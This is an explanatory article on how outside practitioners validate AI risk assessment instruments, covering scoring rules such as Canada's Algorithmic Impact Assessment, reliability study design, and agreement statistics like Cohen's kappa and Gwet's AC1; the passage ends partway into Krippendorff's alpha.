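# How Outside Practitioners Test AI Risk Assessment Tools

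## What is an AI risk assessment instrument, and what does validating one mean?

An AI risk assessment instrument is a fixed set of questions, scales and rules that turns facts about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, into a risk rating. Governments use these instruments to decide how much scrutiny a system needs before launch, and auditors and researchers use them to compare systems or developers. The person who applies an instrument to a case is called an assessor. Validating an instrument means gathering evidence that its ratings are good enough for the ways people use them. Much of that evidence has to come from outside practitioners, people who work in risk, audit, medicine, law or security and did not help write the instrument, because they have only the wording to go on and don't already know what each question was for.

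In an invented example, a city plans to buy a tool that ranks applicants for public housing, and two officials assess the tool separately, using the same file. Their form has five items, which are questions each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 0 to 6 means Low risk, 7 to 13 means Medium and 14 to 20 means High. The city must commission an outside review only if the rating is High.

| Item | First official | Second official |
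|---|---|---|
| Harm to an applicant ranked too low | 1: a longer wait | 4: months without a home |
| Difficulty of undoing a mistake | 1: applicants can appeal | 3: the flat has gone before an appeal succeeds |
| Number of people affected | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 2: income and household size | 3: medical records as well |
| Weight of the ranking in the decision | 0: staff decide | 3: staff rarely depart from the list |
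| Total | 6, Low | 15, High |

The officials' scores differ for several reasons, which need different remedies. They read "harm" differently, which better wording might fix. One of them missed the medical records in the file. On the last item, they disagree about how housing staff will behave once they have a ranked list, and no file can settle that in advance. The totals don't show which official is right, and possibly neither is. The form also has no item on whether the tool learned from past allocations that were themselves unfair. If both totals had been 6, the city would have seen perfect agreement and skipped the review.

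### Four kinds of instrument

Scoring is one step in a longer process. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods for assessing AI risk, lists five usual components: identifying risks, prioritising them, planning mitigations, monitoring, and communicating the results. Instruments matter most in prioritising, which the institute calls subjective. Some methods prioritise risks using numbers, and others use verbal descriptions.

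Impact questionnaires rate a planned use of AI. The best documented is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments must complete before they automate an administrative decision about a client. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers determine an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).

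Severity scores rate a single weakness. The approach comes from software security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a number from 0 to 10 and a matching label such as Medium or Critical.

Maturity and grading rubrics rate how well an organisation does its work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents one that grades each stage of an AI project as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, once for the team's process and once for the outcome. Other rubrics grade AI companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) mentions one from 2024 that scores each of seven criteria from A to F.

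A fourth kind rates what a model writes. One medical example is QAMAI, which the scoping review *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* describes as a rubric for the quality of health information from AI chatbots. Its designers were inspired by mDISCERN, an older, well-validated tool for judging health websites. This kind also includes bias tests that give a model fixed prompts and score its replies.

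### How a score is built

Every instrument has items and a scale for each. It may also have anchors, which are descriptions or examples that fix what a point on a scale means. The housing form had no anchors, so each official decided what the points meant. Written anchors help, but they can leave the hardest distinction unclear. In the Kim rubric, one row covers whether a team has worked out how its AI system will fit the organisation's existing processes. The Industry-Leading description repeats the first sentence of the Intermediate description word for word. The Intermediate description then adds that "some room for improvement" remains, for example by consulting more people. An assessor can therefore withhold the top grade whenever they can think of someone else the team could consult.

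A rule then combines the item scores, and the choice of rule can change the rating even when the answers stay the same. The housing form adds the scores. Suppose the highest single score set the band instead, with 0 or 1 meaning Low, 2 or 3 Medium, and 4 High. The first official's rating would rise to Medium, and the second's would stay High.

The Canadian rule is more elaborate. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 107 from the sections on impact and data. The total is the raw impact score, which roughly measures inherent risk, the risk before counting new safeguards. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A project that earns at least 80% of them has its raw score reduced by 15%, and a project that earns less gets no reduction. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, falls into one of four severity bands: Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%),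 Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (above 75%).

A single mitigation point can therefore change a project's level. A project with 48 risk points and 61 mitigation points just misses the 80% mark, so it keeps its 48 points (28% of the maximum) and falls in Level II. With one more mitigation point, its score drops to 40.8 (24%) and it falls in Level I.

That one point determines whether a project needs peer review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), projects at Levels II and III need at least one outside expert, projects at Level IV need at least two, and projects at Level I need none. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that handles a claims workload list a raw score of 30, Level 1, and "None" under peer review. The reviewers' first task is to check the answers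 on the form against the evidence and confirm the level, so a project wrongly scored at Level I has no reviewer to catch the error. Departments do have to publish their results, so an outsider might still object.

Missing information can also make a tool seem less risky than it is. The Canadian instructions tell an assessor who does not know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the project earns no credit, but on risk questions it assumes the lowest risk. For example, an official who could not find out whether the housing tool used medical records would have to score it as if it posed the least risk on that point.

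Band names are conventions as well. Under the bands listed by the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a CVSS score of 9.5 is High in version 2.0, which has no Critical band, but Critical in versions 3.x and 4.0. Instruments also change over time. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute counted 48 risk questions and 33 mitigation questions in the Canadian tool, while the tool's May 2026 page lists 65 and 41. Evidence about one version therefore does not automatically apply to the next.

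### Reliability and validity

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) define properties that a good risk metric needs. A reliable metric gives the same value whoever does the measuring, as long as the system stays the same. A valid metric measures what it is meant to measure. Metrics should also be monotonic, so that an improvement in the system shows up in the score. The paper is about metrics that software computes from a model, but its definitions also suit forms that people fill in. The Canadian rule does poorly on monotonicity, since a department can raise its mitigation score from 0 to 61 without changing the final score. That may be deliberate, as a way to reward only thorough mitigation, but it makes the level a poor guide to how much a department has done.

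Reliability is the degree to which repeated assessments of the same case give the same score. When different people make the assessments, this is called inter-rater agreement, which statisticians measure with several coefficients. The housing form fails on inter-rater agreement.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating the score as a measure of risk. It applies only to a particular use of the score, so an instrument could sort housing tools sensibly and be useless for medical chatbots. There are three kinds of evidence, and an instrument can do well on one and badly on another.

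- **Coverage of the right matters.** People who know the field go through the items and look for what is missing or irrelevant. A tenants' lawyer would probably have spotted that the housing form had nothing on unfair past allocations.
- **Agreement with other measures.** If two instruments measure the same thing, they should put cases in roughly the same order.
- **Prediction of outcomes.** Systems rated High should go on to harm people more often, or more badly, than systems rated Low. This is the evidence a regulator would most like to have, and it takes longest to collect because someone has to record the harm.

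*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) tested whether different measures of bias agree. The researchers ran ten bias instruments, including one of their own, on ten frontier models and found that the instruments disagreed about which models were more biased. Only two of the ten reached even moderate reliability. Instruments that probe directly for racial bias could not rank the models, because safety training had left almost no variation between them on that measure. The researchers had rebuilt all ten instruments from their published designs and had not yet checked the rebuilt versions against the original results, so the rebuilding could explain some of the disagreement.

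Low reliability limits how closely an instrument's scores can agree with another instrument's and how well they can predict later harm. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, treats each score as a true value plus random error and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Under this theory, the correlation between a score and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. If an instrument's scores depend mostly on who does the scoring, its reliability is below 0.5 and its correlation with later harm must be below about 0.71, even if the true values track harm perfectly.

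High reliability does not guarantee validity. The city could train its officials to enter 0 for the last item whenever staff formally make the final decision. The officials would then agree every time, but they would all miss a ranking that staff never override. Such training raises agreement whether the shared habit is sound or mistaken, so a good agreement figure alone provides little information about risk.

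Testing the instrument is easily confused with testing the AI system. To test the housing tool, an engineer would run it on past applications and count the errors for each group of applicants. To test the form, a researcher would hold the tool fixed, give twenty officials the same file, and compare their ratings. A form can produce reliable, accurate ratings of a dangerous system and poor ratings of a harmless one. One project often produces findings about both the system and the instrument. Kim and colleagues, for example, learned about a document-tagging system at a private firm by applying their rubric to it. They also found that the instrument's interview questions had gaps for some roles and project stages, and they rewrote the questions before moving on to a second case.

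### How few tools anyone has tested

In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue as of 17 July 2025, including software and training courses.

The most cited figure on testing comes from Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They searched the literature, narrowed 1,313 papers to 416 relevant ones, and ended with 226 tools for responsible AI. For each they looked for any sign that its makers had checked its usability or its effectiveness. They found some for 82 tools, or 36.3%, and none for the other 63.7%. (The paper gives the second group as 151 tools. It should be 144, which is also the number that fits the percentage.)

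Kuehnert and colleagues accepted even a hypothetical case study as validation, so Model Cards, the widely used summary sheets for AI models, passed with two invented examples. But they looked only at each tool's own documentation and would have missed tests that other people ran later. The 226 tools also include software libraries and documentation templates that produce no risk rating. Usability and effectiveness are also different properties from reliability and validity. Any tool whose makers had published a check of whether two assessors agree would presumably be among the 82, so the share with that kind of evidence is probably well below a third.

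Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined what testing consists of when it happens. They define usability as how easily particular groups can use a tool, and effectiveness as how far one can show that using it causes the intended change. They read 37 publications about 27 tools. Most dealt with usability, typically through small qualitative studies with one person at a time, and only four directly discussed effectiveness. Workshops were the most common method, used in nine publications. In three, the developers reported on their own experience of using the tool. Some teams recruited all their participants from the large technology company where they worked, and others relied on computer science students. Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 candidates, so four in 37 is not a rate for the field.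 It is consistent with the larger count, though, and suggests that many tools that are considered validated have been shown only to be usable.

A newer count would be useful. Kim and colleagues still cited the two-thirds figure at a conference in June 2026, but their paper has the same two lead authors as the original count, so citing the figure again does not confirm it. Other recent reviews measured different things. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies practise responsible AI and found two that ran controlled experiments. In medicine, the scoping review of appraisal tools and reporting guides found a full account of how 15 of them had been developed, a partial account for 6, and no adequate account for 23. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that there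 was no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe or how likely the harms are.

Scores can do harm before anyone has tested them. The World Privacy Forum (2024), discussing the Canadian tool, warned that ratings from such instruments can create risks of their own when they contain errors or people misread them, especially where documentation is thin.

Even teams that take validation seriously tend to stop before anyone outside the team applies the instrument. Kim and colleagues set out to supply the evidence that other tools lacked, and they tried their rubric on two real systems, including a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. But the people who applied the rubric were members of the research team. Six outside experts in assurance, auditing or governance each heard a ten-minute presentation and then said how usable and effective they expected the rubric to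 be.

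## How do outside practitioners test an instrument?

Outside practitioners test an instrument in five main ways. They read its text, try it on their own work, score the same cases as other people without conferring, talk through their reasoning while they score, or score a case again after a delay. Each method tests something different, so a good result from one is only weak evidence that the instrument would do well on the others.

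| Design | What practitioners do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Read the items, scales and rules | Missing topics, overlapping items, unclear wording | Whether people score real cases alike |
| Pilot | Apply a draft to their own work | Whether users can finish it, and what evidence they lack | Agreement, if each case has only one assessor |
| Independent scoring | Score the same cases separately | How much a rating depends on who gives it | Whether the rating they agree on is right |
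| Think-aloud session | Say what they are thinking as they score | How they read an item and which facts they use | How common a misreading is, since groups are small |
| Repeat scoring | Score the same case again weeks or months later | Whether one person is consistent | Whether different people are |

Only independent scoring measures agreement between assessors, and such scoring is rare even in fields that have used risk instruments for decades. In a 2013 review cited in the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Desmarais and Singh found that fewer than 4% of evaluations of tools used in prisons and probation had examined agreement between assessors. The bureau suggests that such studies may be scarce because they take longer than other kinds of validation.

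The designs work best together. In the invented housing example, one official scored the ranking's weight in the decision as 0 and the other scored it as 3. Independent scoring would reveal that gap but not the reason for it. A think-aloud session might show that the first official was picturing the written procedure and the second was picturing what staff do when they are busy. Repeating the scoring three months later would then show whether each official's interpretation is stable. If both give the same answers again, the form's writers have two stable interpretations to choose between. If the answers drift, the item is probably too vague to apply consistently.

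Researchers have used think-aloud sessions to study AI risk work, but mostly to test aids for assessors rather than scoring instruments. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners thought aloud while writing privacy impact assessments for AI product concepts such as a meeting assistant, and 13 privacy experts then judged the reports independently. In *RiskLens* (2026), participants also drew diagrams of how they would assess a product's risks before and after using the software, so the researchers could see which considerations had changed. Both methods would also be suitable for testing a scoring form.

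In a pilot, the intended users try an instrument in their real work, as Australian government agencies did with a draft assessment tool. Testers can also try to make an instrument give a wrong result, which requires a different set-up.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used expert review and two pilots. Their rubric is one part of a framework for assessors from outside the organisation that built the AI system. The other parts are a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a project, interview questions for each role, and a template for the final report. The assessor interviews people in up to six roles, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, and collects data, code and documents. The interviews supply the evidence for the process grades, and the documents and data for the outcome grades.

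The rubric, which the team calls a maturity matrix, has 41 rows covering the life of a project. Each row gets two grades, so a full assessment has 82. One row is about what a team will do if its model causes harm. A team is graded Lagging on process if it has not thought about this. A Basic team has thought about it, but its options are limited and may not include switching the model off. An Intermediate team has planned for the most likely and most serious situations, with ways to switch the model off, roll it back or override it. An Industry-Leading team has done the same for "a sufficient number" of situations, and the assessor must decide how many that is.

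The overall rating uses a separate four-point scale. A 1 means the assessor did not have enough access to judge, a 2 means the system falls short of baseline expectations, a 3 means it meets them, and a 4 means it follows best practice. The system's lowest grade limits its rating, so one Lagging grade keeps it at 2 and one Basic grade keeps it at 3 at most. A 4 requires Intermediate or better on every row.

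This rule makes agreement between assessors especially important. Suppose two assessors agree on 81 of the 82 grades, all of them Intermediate or better, but one grades the team's plan for handling harm as Lagging and the other grades it as Basic. The assessor who chose Lagging reports that the system fails baseline expectations, while the other reports that it meets them. The blurred line between Intermediate and Industry-Leading matters less, because both grades count the same under the rule.

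Two members of the research team ran both pilots. The first covered the document-tagging tool that a private firm had already retired. They interviewed four of the firm's employees: a designer, a leader, a developer, and a developer who also handled deployment. The second covered the public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people: one leader, three end-users, and three people who had designed, built and deployed the tool. Each interview took one to two hours.

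The interviews revealed problems. Leaders at the firm had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was technically feasible, and the designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user had no way to find out the model's downstream effects.

The first pilot exposed gaps in the interview questions, but it was a weak test of the matrix because the team had drawn on what the firm's employees said in that pilot to write it. Only the test on the housing tool could show whether the matrix suited a system it was not based on.

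Both pilots left the outcome half of the matrix largely untested. The team did not collect either system's underlying data, performance results or documentation. Under the framework's rules, an assessor who lacks the access to grade even one row must give the whole system the lowest rating, so neither pilot could have produced a complete assessment.

The interviews also had limits as evidence. Project staff had changed in both organisations, and one housing end-user found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. The same person struggled with the questions themselves and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. The team interviewed nobody from an affected community in either pilot.

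The expert review drew on six people whom the team found through its own contacts and their referrals. Three had worked in large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car manufacturer, and one was a director at a non-profit. Most of them thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn. Their criticisms were more specific:

- One thought the definitions of "designer" and "deployer" were too broad for some organisations.
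- Three wanted changes for companies that build on another firm's model, such as a new "integrator" role.
- One found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.
- One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to assurance by a third party.

The experts disagreed about errors. Two did not think the process was prone to them. Three, half the group, expected errors to arise from gaps in assessors' skills or from inconsistent judgements between assessors, and one of these three warned that errors could be "quite severe". The study could not show whether scoring was inconsistent, because nobody had two assessors grade the same system separately and compare the grades. The experts had seen only a ten-minute presentation, so their views on usability were predictions. In the paper's only comparison between people, two team members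 checked that they had picked out similar themes in three interview transcripts.

Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years. A test of whether auditors agree would be much cheaper. The team could give the seven housing interviews to a dozen auditors and ask each to fill in the process half of the matrix independently.

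### A scoring study, step by step

If the city wants to run such a test on its housing form, it has decisions to make before anyone scores a file. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, a commentary by statistical consultants, lists questions to settle first, including whether to compare different assessors or the same assessor over time, which assessors the results should apply to, what might explain disagreement, and how to analyse the scores. The city should also write down what it expects, for example that officials will disagree most about how much weight staff give to the ranking. Otherwise it can search the results for a pattern and present it as a finding. The researchers who tested a scale for grading clinical trials in *Inter-rater reliability of the extended Composite Quality Score (CQS-2)* posted their full plan online before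 they began.

The city then chooses the cases, which should span all the severity bands and cluster near the thresholds. A file whose correct total is 2 will be rated Low even if two officials' scores differ by several points, whereas at 6 a single point changes the band. The city can't know the correct totals in advance, but it can sort candidate files by a provisional score.

*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) shows how thorough this selection can be. The researchers started with 19,498 biopsies and sorted them into 20 groups by the original diagnosis, the woman's age and the density of her breast tissue. They took extra cases of two diagnoses that pathologists find hard, one of which pathologists had misclassified more than half the time in earlier research. Three experts independently diagnosed each case,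 then discussed their disagreements over a shared microscope until they reached a consensus, which became the reference score. The researchers chose the size of the study to test their hypothesis that there would be more disagreement over younger women's biopsies. With 60 cases in a batch and 100 pathologists, the study would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference in error rates as small as 4.8%.

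Because the study includes so many hard cases, agreement will be lower than in daily work, where most cases are easier. Oster and colleagues planned to correct for this by weighting the results by how common each diagnosis is. A city that skipped this correction would make its form look worse than it is.

Every assessor should then see the same evidence, frozen on a fixed date. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3 using frozen copies of two projects' files. They gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one point 96.7% of the time. Because both had the same files, the researchers could see that the assessors tended to disagree when a document described a safeguard but the files held nothing they could inspect to confirm it.

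An interview is harder to hold constant across assessors than a file. In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, a project on disability claims, one psychiatrist interviewed each claimant and three others scored the video. This shows how far experts differ in judging the same interview, but not whether they would have asked the same questions. Using a fixed file has a similar weakness, because it does not test whether officials would have found the relevant documents themselves.

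Assessors should be people who will use the instrument but have no stake in the result. For the clinical-trials scale, each of the four investigators nominated one assessor with no known ties to the team. Three of the investigators told only the lead investigator whom they had chosen, and did not learn one another's choices until the scoring was over. Overlap between assessors and developers is sometimes hard to avoid. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. One of the six had helped write the simulated users, so the researchers excluded that person's answers from analyses of how realistic or how risky those users seemed.

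Assessors practise on calibration cases before the test, and the researchers must keep those cases out of the results. Otherwise the figures partly measure how well assessors remember discussing them. *Development of the Observation Schedule for Children with Autism–Anxiety, Behaviour and Parenting* kept its training videos separate for this reason. The team also met about once a month to settle scoring questions, which keeps assessors' scoring from diverging over a long project. But agreement measured under those conditions applies to people who talk regularly. Officials in different departments, each with a form and a manual, might agree less.

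Finally, each assessor scores alone, and the researchers keep every item score along with a short reason for it. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel of technical and business staff scored AI platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The researchers did not keep the individual scores, so they could not calculate agreement afterwards. Totals can also hide disagreement, since two officials can both reach 10 by giving opposite answers to several items. The reasons help most in revising the form. If an assessor writes "Staff decide" next to a 0, for example, the form's authors can see which reading they need to rule out.

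### Should every assessor score every case?

If every official scores every file, researchers can tell whether an official's high scores come from harsh scoring or from risky files, because everyone has scored the same files. But this takes a lot of time. With 20 officials, 30 files and an hour per file, each official would need 30 hours. If only four officials score each file, the study needs 120 scores instead of 600, and each official needs six hours on average.

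The city can arrange those 120 scores in two ways. It can form five fixed teams of four and give each team its own six files, or mix the teams so that each official shares files with many colleagues. Fixed teams are simpler to organise, but if one team's scores are high, its members may be harsh or its files may be riskier. It helps to balance the batches, as Oster and colleagues did when they divided 240 cases into four batches of 60 and used the experts' difficulty ratings to spread hard cases evenly.

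*Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs* (Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove) used simulations to compare ways of dividing cases among assessors before a test of a Dutch youth-justice instrument. The simulations fixed the total at 384 scores and varied how many assessors scored each case. The 95% interval around the reliability estimate was on average 0.20 wide with two or four assessors per case and 0.23 wide with eight. Smaller teams gave slightly more precise estimates because the same number of scores covered more cases. Neither mixing the teams nor changing the number of cases per assessor made a substantial difference to precision.

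Those results are about a single figure for overall reliability. A city that also wants to know which officials score harshly has a better reason to mix its teams. Few young people were available for the Dutch test, so Jorgensen and colleagues recommended teams of four, even though teams of two would have allowed more cases. The choice also affects the statistics. *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability* explains that the standard calculation for one widely used measure is not straightforward when some assessors skip some cases by design.

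### Two scoring studies from other fields

Child protection and counter-terrorism have larger tests than any of the AI examples above. Only the counter-terrorism study also compared assessors with reference scores.

The first study tested the ARIJ, which Dutch child-welfare workers use to judge whether a child is safe now and how likely future maltreatment is. The 128 assessors were 39 professionals from a family-support agency, 24 from a child-protection agency and 65 master's students. The assessors were outsiders, but three of the four researchers had helped develop the instrument. The researchers prepared 24 case descriptions of about 600 words each from real files, 12 from each agency. Each assessor scored four, and professionals saw only cases from their own agency.

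Assessors answered yes, no or unknown to each risk item, and a formula turned the answers into a low, medium or high risk of future maltreatment. The assessors did not see this result, and they also gave their own overall judgement of the risk. The researchers measured agreement with a chance-corrected coefficient, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement on the formula's risk level ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across the groups, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the assessors' own judgements. Agreement on individual items varied far more. It was at least 0.91 in every group on whether the child was under five, but never above 0.18 on whether a caregiver had a history of abusing a child. A formula that draws on 23 items can give the same risk level even when assessors disagree about one of them, whereas under the Carnegie Mellon rule one low grade decides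 the result.

The researchers acknowledged that the formula's high agreement figures may be inflated. Most of the cases came out as high risk, and assessors agree easily when nearly every case belongs in one band. More cases near the thresholds would have made the test harder and more informative.

At least three months later, 51 of the 63 professionals scored their four cases again. They partly recognised the cases but said they did not remember their answers. Agreement between each professional's earlier and later overall judgements was 0.66 in one agency and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 between colleagues. The researchers concluded that professionals may each interpret the items consistently, but differently from their colleagues. If so, general practice with the form won't make their judgements agree more, and the agencies would need clearer items or joint training.

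The second study tested the Extremism Risk Guidelines, which the prison and probation service in England and Wales uses for people convicted of extremist offences. The instrument's 22 items are grouped under engagement with a cause, intent to cause harm, and capability to do so. Assessors mark each item as not present, partly present or strongly present. *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)* (Powis, Randhawa-Horne and colleagues, 2019) reports two tests. In one, two researchers with more than five years' experience of the instrument scored 50 real cases. In the other, 33 of the 45 practitioners who had recently trained on it scored two invented cases, an extreme right-wing offender called Mr G and an Islamist offender called Mr H. Psychologists who had developed the instrument wrote both cases to be challenging and set the reference scores.

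The two researchers agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of 0.91 or higher for each group of items. The practitioners' results were mixed.

| Group of items | Mr G: raw agreement | Mr G: coefficient | Mr H: raw agreement | Mr H: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 78.3% | 0.57 | 82.2% | 0.63 |
| Intent | 59.2% | 0.14 | 78.6% | 0.25 |
| Capability | 80.1% | 0.52 | 86.5% | 0.71 |

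Agreement was weaker on intent. On the item "harmful end objectives", it was only 51% for Mr G and 50% for Mr H, close to what an even split between two answers would give. Powis and colleagues suspected that people confused this item with a neighbouring one, "harmful means to an end". The first covers whether the person's goal itself requires harm, and the second covers whether the person would do harm to reach a goal. The researchers recommended clearer definitions and more training.

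The gap between researchers and practitioners partly reflects differences in their cases and in how the figures were calculated, not only differences in skill. The researchers worked from files that earlier assessors had organised around the instrument, while the practitioners had new cases that were meant to be difficult. For intent, the researchers' coefficient is based on 50 cases, while each of the practitioners' coefficients is based on six items in one case. The correction for chance also partly explains how a coefficient can be as low as 0.25 when raw agreement is 78.6%.

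Powis and colleagues had reference scores, so they could also check each practitioner separately, which the ARIJ researchers could not do. The average match was 0.65 for Mr G and 0.73 for Mr H, but individual scores ranged from 0.17, barely better than chance, to a perfect 1.00. A high match means that a practitioner reads the items as the developers do, but it does not show that the developers were right about how dangerous such a person would be.

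The wide range led the researchers to make an unplanned comparison between 25 experienced practitioners and 8 inexperienced ones. On Mr G, agreement with the reference scores was 0.73 for the experienced group and 0.45 for the inexperienced group. On Mr H, the two groups were almost the same (0.72 and 0.73). In the Dutch study, students, most of whom had never used the ARIJ, agreed with one another about as well as professionals did on nearly every measure. Experience may matter more for the extremism instrument because using it requires some knowledge of the cause behind the offence, and the researchers point out that practitioners see fewer extreme right-wing offenders. But one group had only eight people and only one case was right-wing, so the difference could also come from something peculiar to Mr G.

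## How is disagreement between assessors measured?

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with several statistics. These can give very different figures for the same ratings, as they did for the practitioners' ratings of Mr H's intent in the counter-terrorism study.

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of cases to which two assessors give the same rating. With more than two assessors, researchers usually calculate the share of pairs that agree. If three of four officials rate a system High and the fourth rates it Low, three of the six pairs agree, so exact agreement on that system is 50%. The figure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two officials who chose between High and Low by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

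### Correcting for chance

Most coefficients that correct for luck have the same form:

Coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coefficients all give 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but they differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which compares two assessors, estimates it from how often each assessor uses each rating. If one official rates 20% of systems High, another rates 30% High, and each rates the rest Low, they would agree by chance on High for 6% of systems (0.2 × 0.3) and on Low for 56% (0.8 × 0.7), a total of 62%.

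The correction matters most when one rating is rare. Suppose two assessors rate two sets of 100 AI systems as High or Low, and High ratings are rare in one set and common in the other.

| | High is rare | High is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say High | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says High | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says High | 4 | 4 |
| Both say Low | 90 | 46 |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
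| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When High is rare, each assessor gives that rating to 6 of the 100 systems. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. When High is common, each assessor gives it to half the systems. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

The assessors disagree on eight systems in each set. If they had rated at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed on 50 systems in the set where High is common and on only about 11 in the set where it is rare. Their agreement is therefore much better than chance in the first set but only slightly better in the second.

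The low kappa points to a real problem. When High is rare, the assessors agree on only two of the ten systems that at least one of them rates High. If one assessor rates a system High, the other does so a third of the time (2 of 6), compared with 92% of the time (46 of 50) when High is common. Nearly all of the 92% exact agreement when High is rare comes from systems that both rated Low. A city that sends only High systems to outside review would learn more from the kappa than from the exact agreement.

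The statistician Kilem Gwet sees such low values as a defect in kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two people classify 125 study participants and agree on 118 of them, or 94.4%, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet argues that kappa and pi estimate chance agreement badly when one category is very rare or very common. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests the problem tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, which would include many sets of AI systems.

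Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that people guess only on hard cases, and it estimates the number of hard cases from how evenly the ratings are spread across the categories. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of systems rated High. With q categories, it is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories, divided by q − 1. When High is rare, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) ÷ (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. When High is common, chance agreement is 0.50, as it is for kappa, so both coefficients are 0.84.

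AC1's assumption is doubtful for risk forms. Gwet argues in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that if everyone puts every case in one category, "the raters must know what they are doing". But two officials who tick Low every time without opening the file would also get an AC1 of 1. Suppose the two assessors in the rare-High set had each rated four cases High that the other rated Low, and had both rated the remaining 92 Low. They would never have agreed on a High, yet exact agreement would still be 92% and AC1 would still be 0.91, while kappa would fall to −0.04. In Gwet's example of 125 participants, the two raters also never agreed on anyone in the rarer category.

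Kappa's own weakness here is that a few cases can change it a lot. If both assessors had rated two of the eight disputed systems High, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. Researchers can avoid much of the argument by publishing the four counts, so that readers can calculate either coefficient and see how many High ratings it depends on.

### Giving credit for near misses

Kappa and AC1 count every disagreement as total. On a form with Low, Medium and High bands, a split between Medium and High counts as much as one between Low and High. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It has the same form as ordinary kappa, but each pair of ratings earns between 0 and 1 towards both observed and chance agreement. The commonest scheme uses quadratic weights:

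Credit = 1 − (bands apart ÷ greatest possible distance)²

With three bands, ratings in neighbouring bands get partial credit of 0.75, and a split between Low and High gets none. Linear weights, which don't square the distance between bands, would give neighbouring ratings 0.5.

*Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* gives an example in which two people rate the same eight items on a three-step scale. They agree on six and are one step apart on the other two. Quadratic weights raise observed agreement from 75% to 94% and chance agreement from 34% to 72%, so kappa rises from 0.62 to 0.78. Quadratic weights usually give higher values than linear ones, according to *The dependence of chance-corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter*, so researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

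Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

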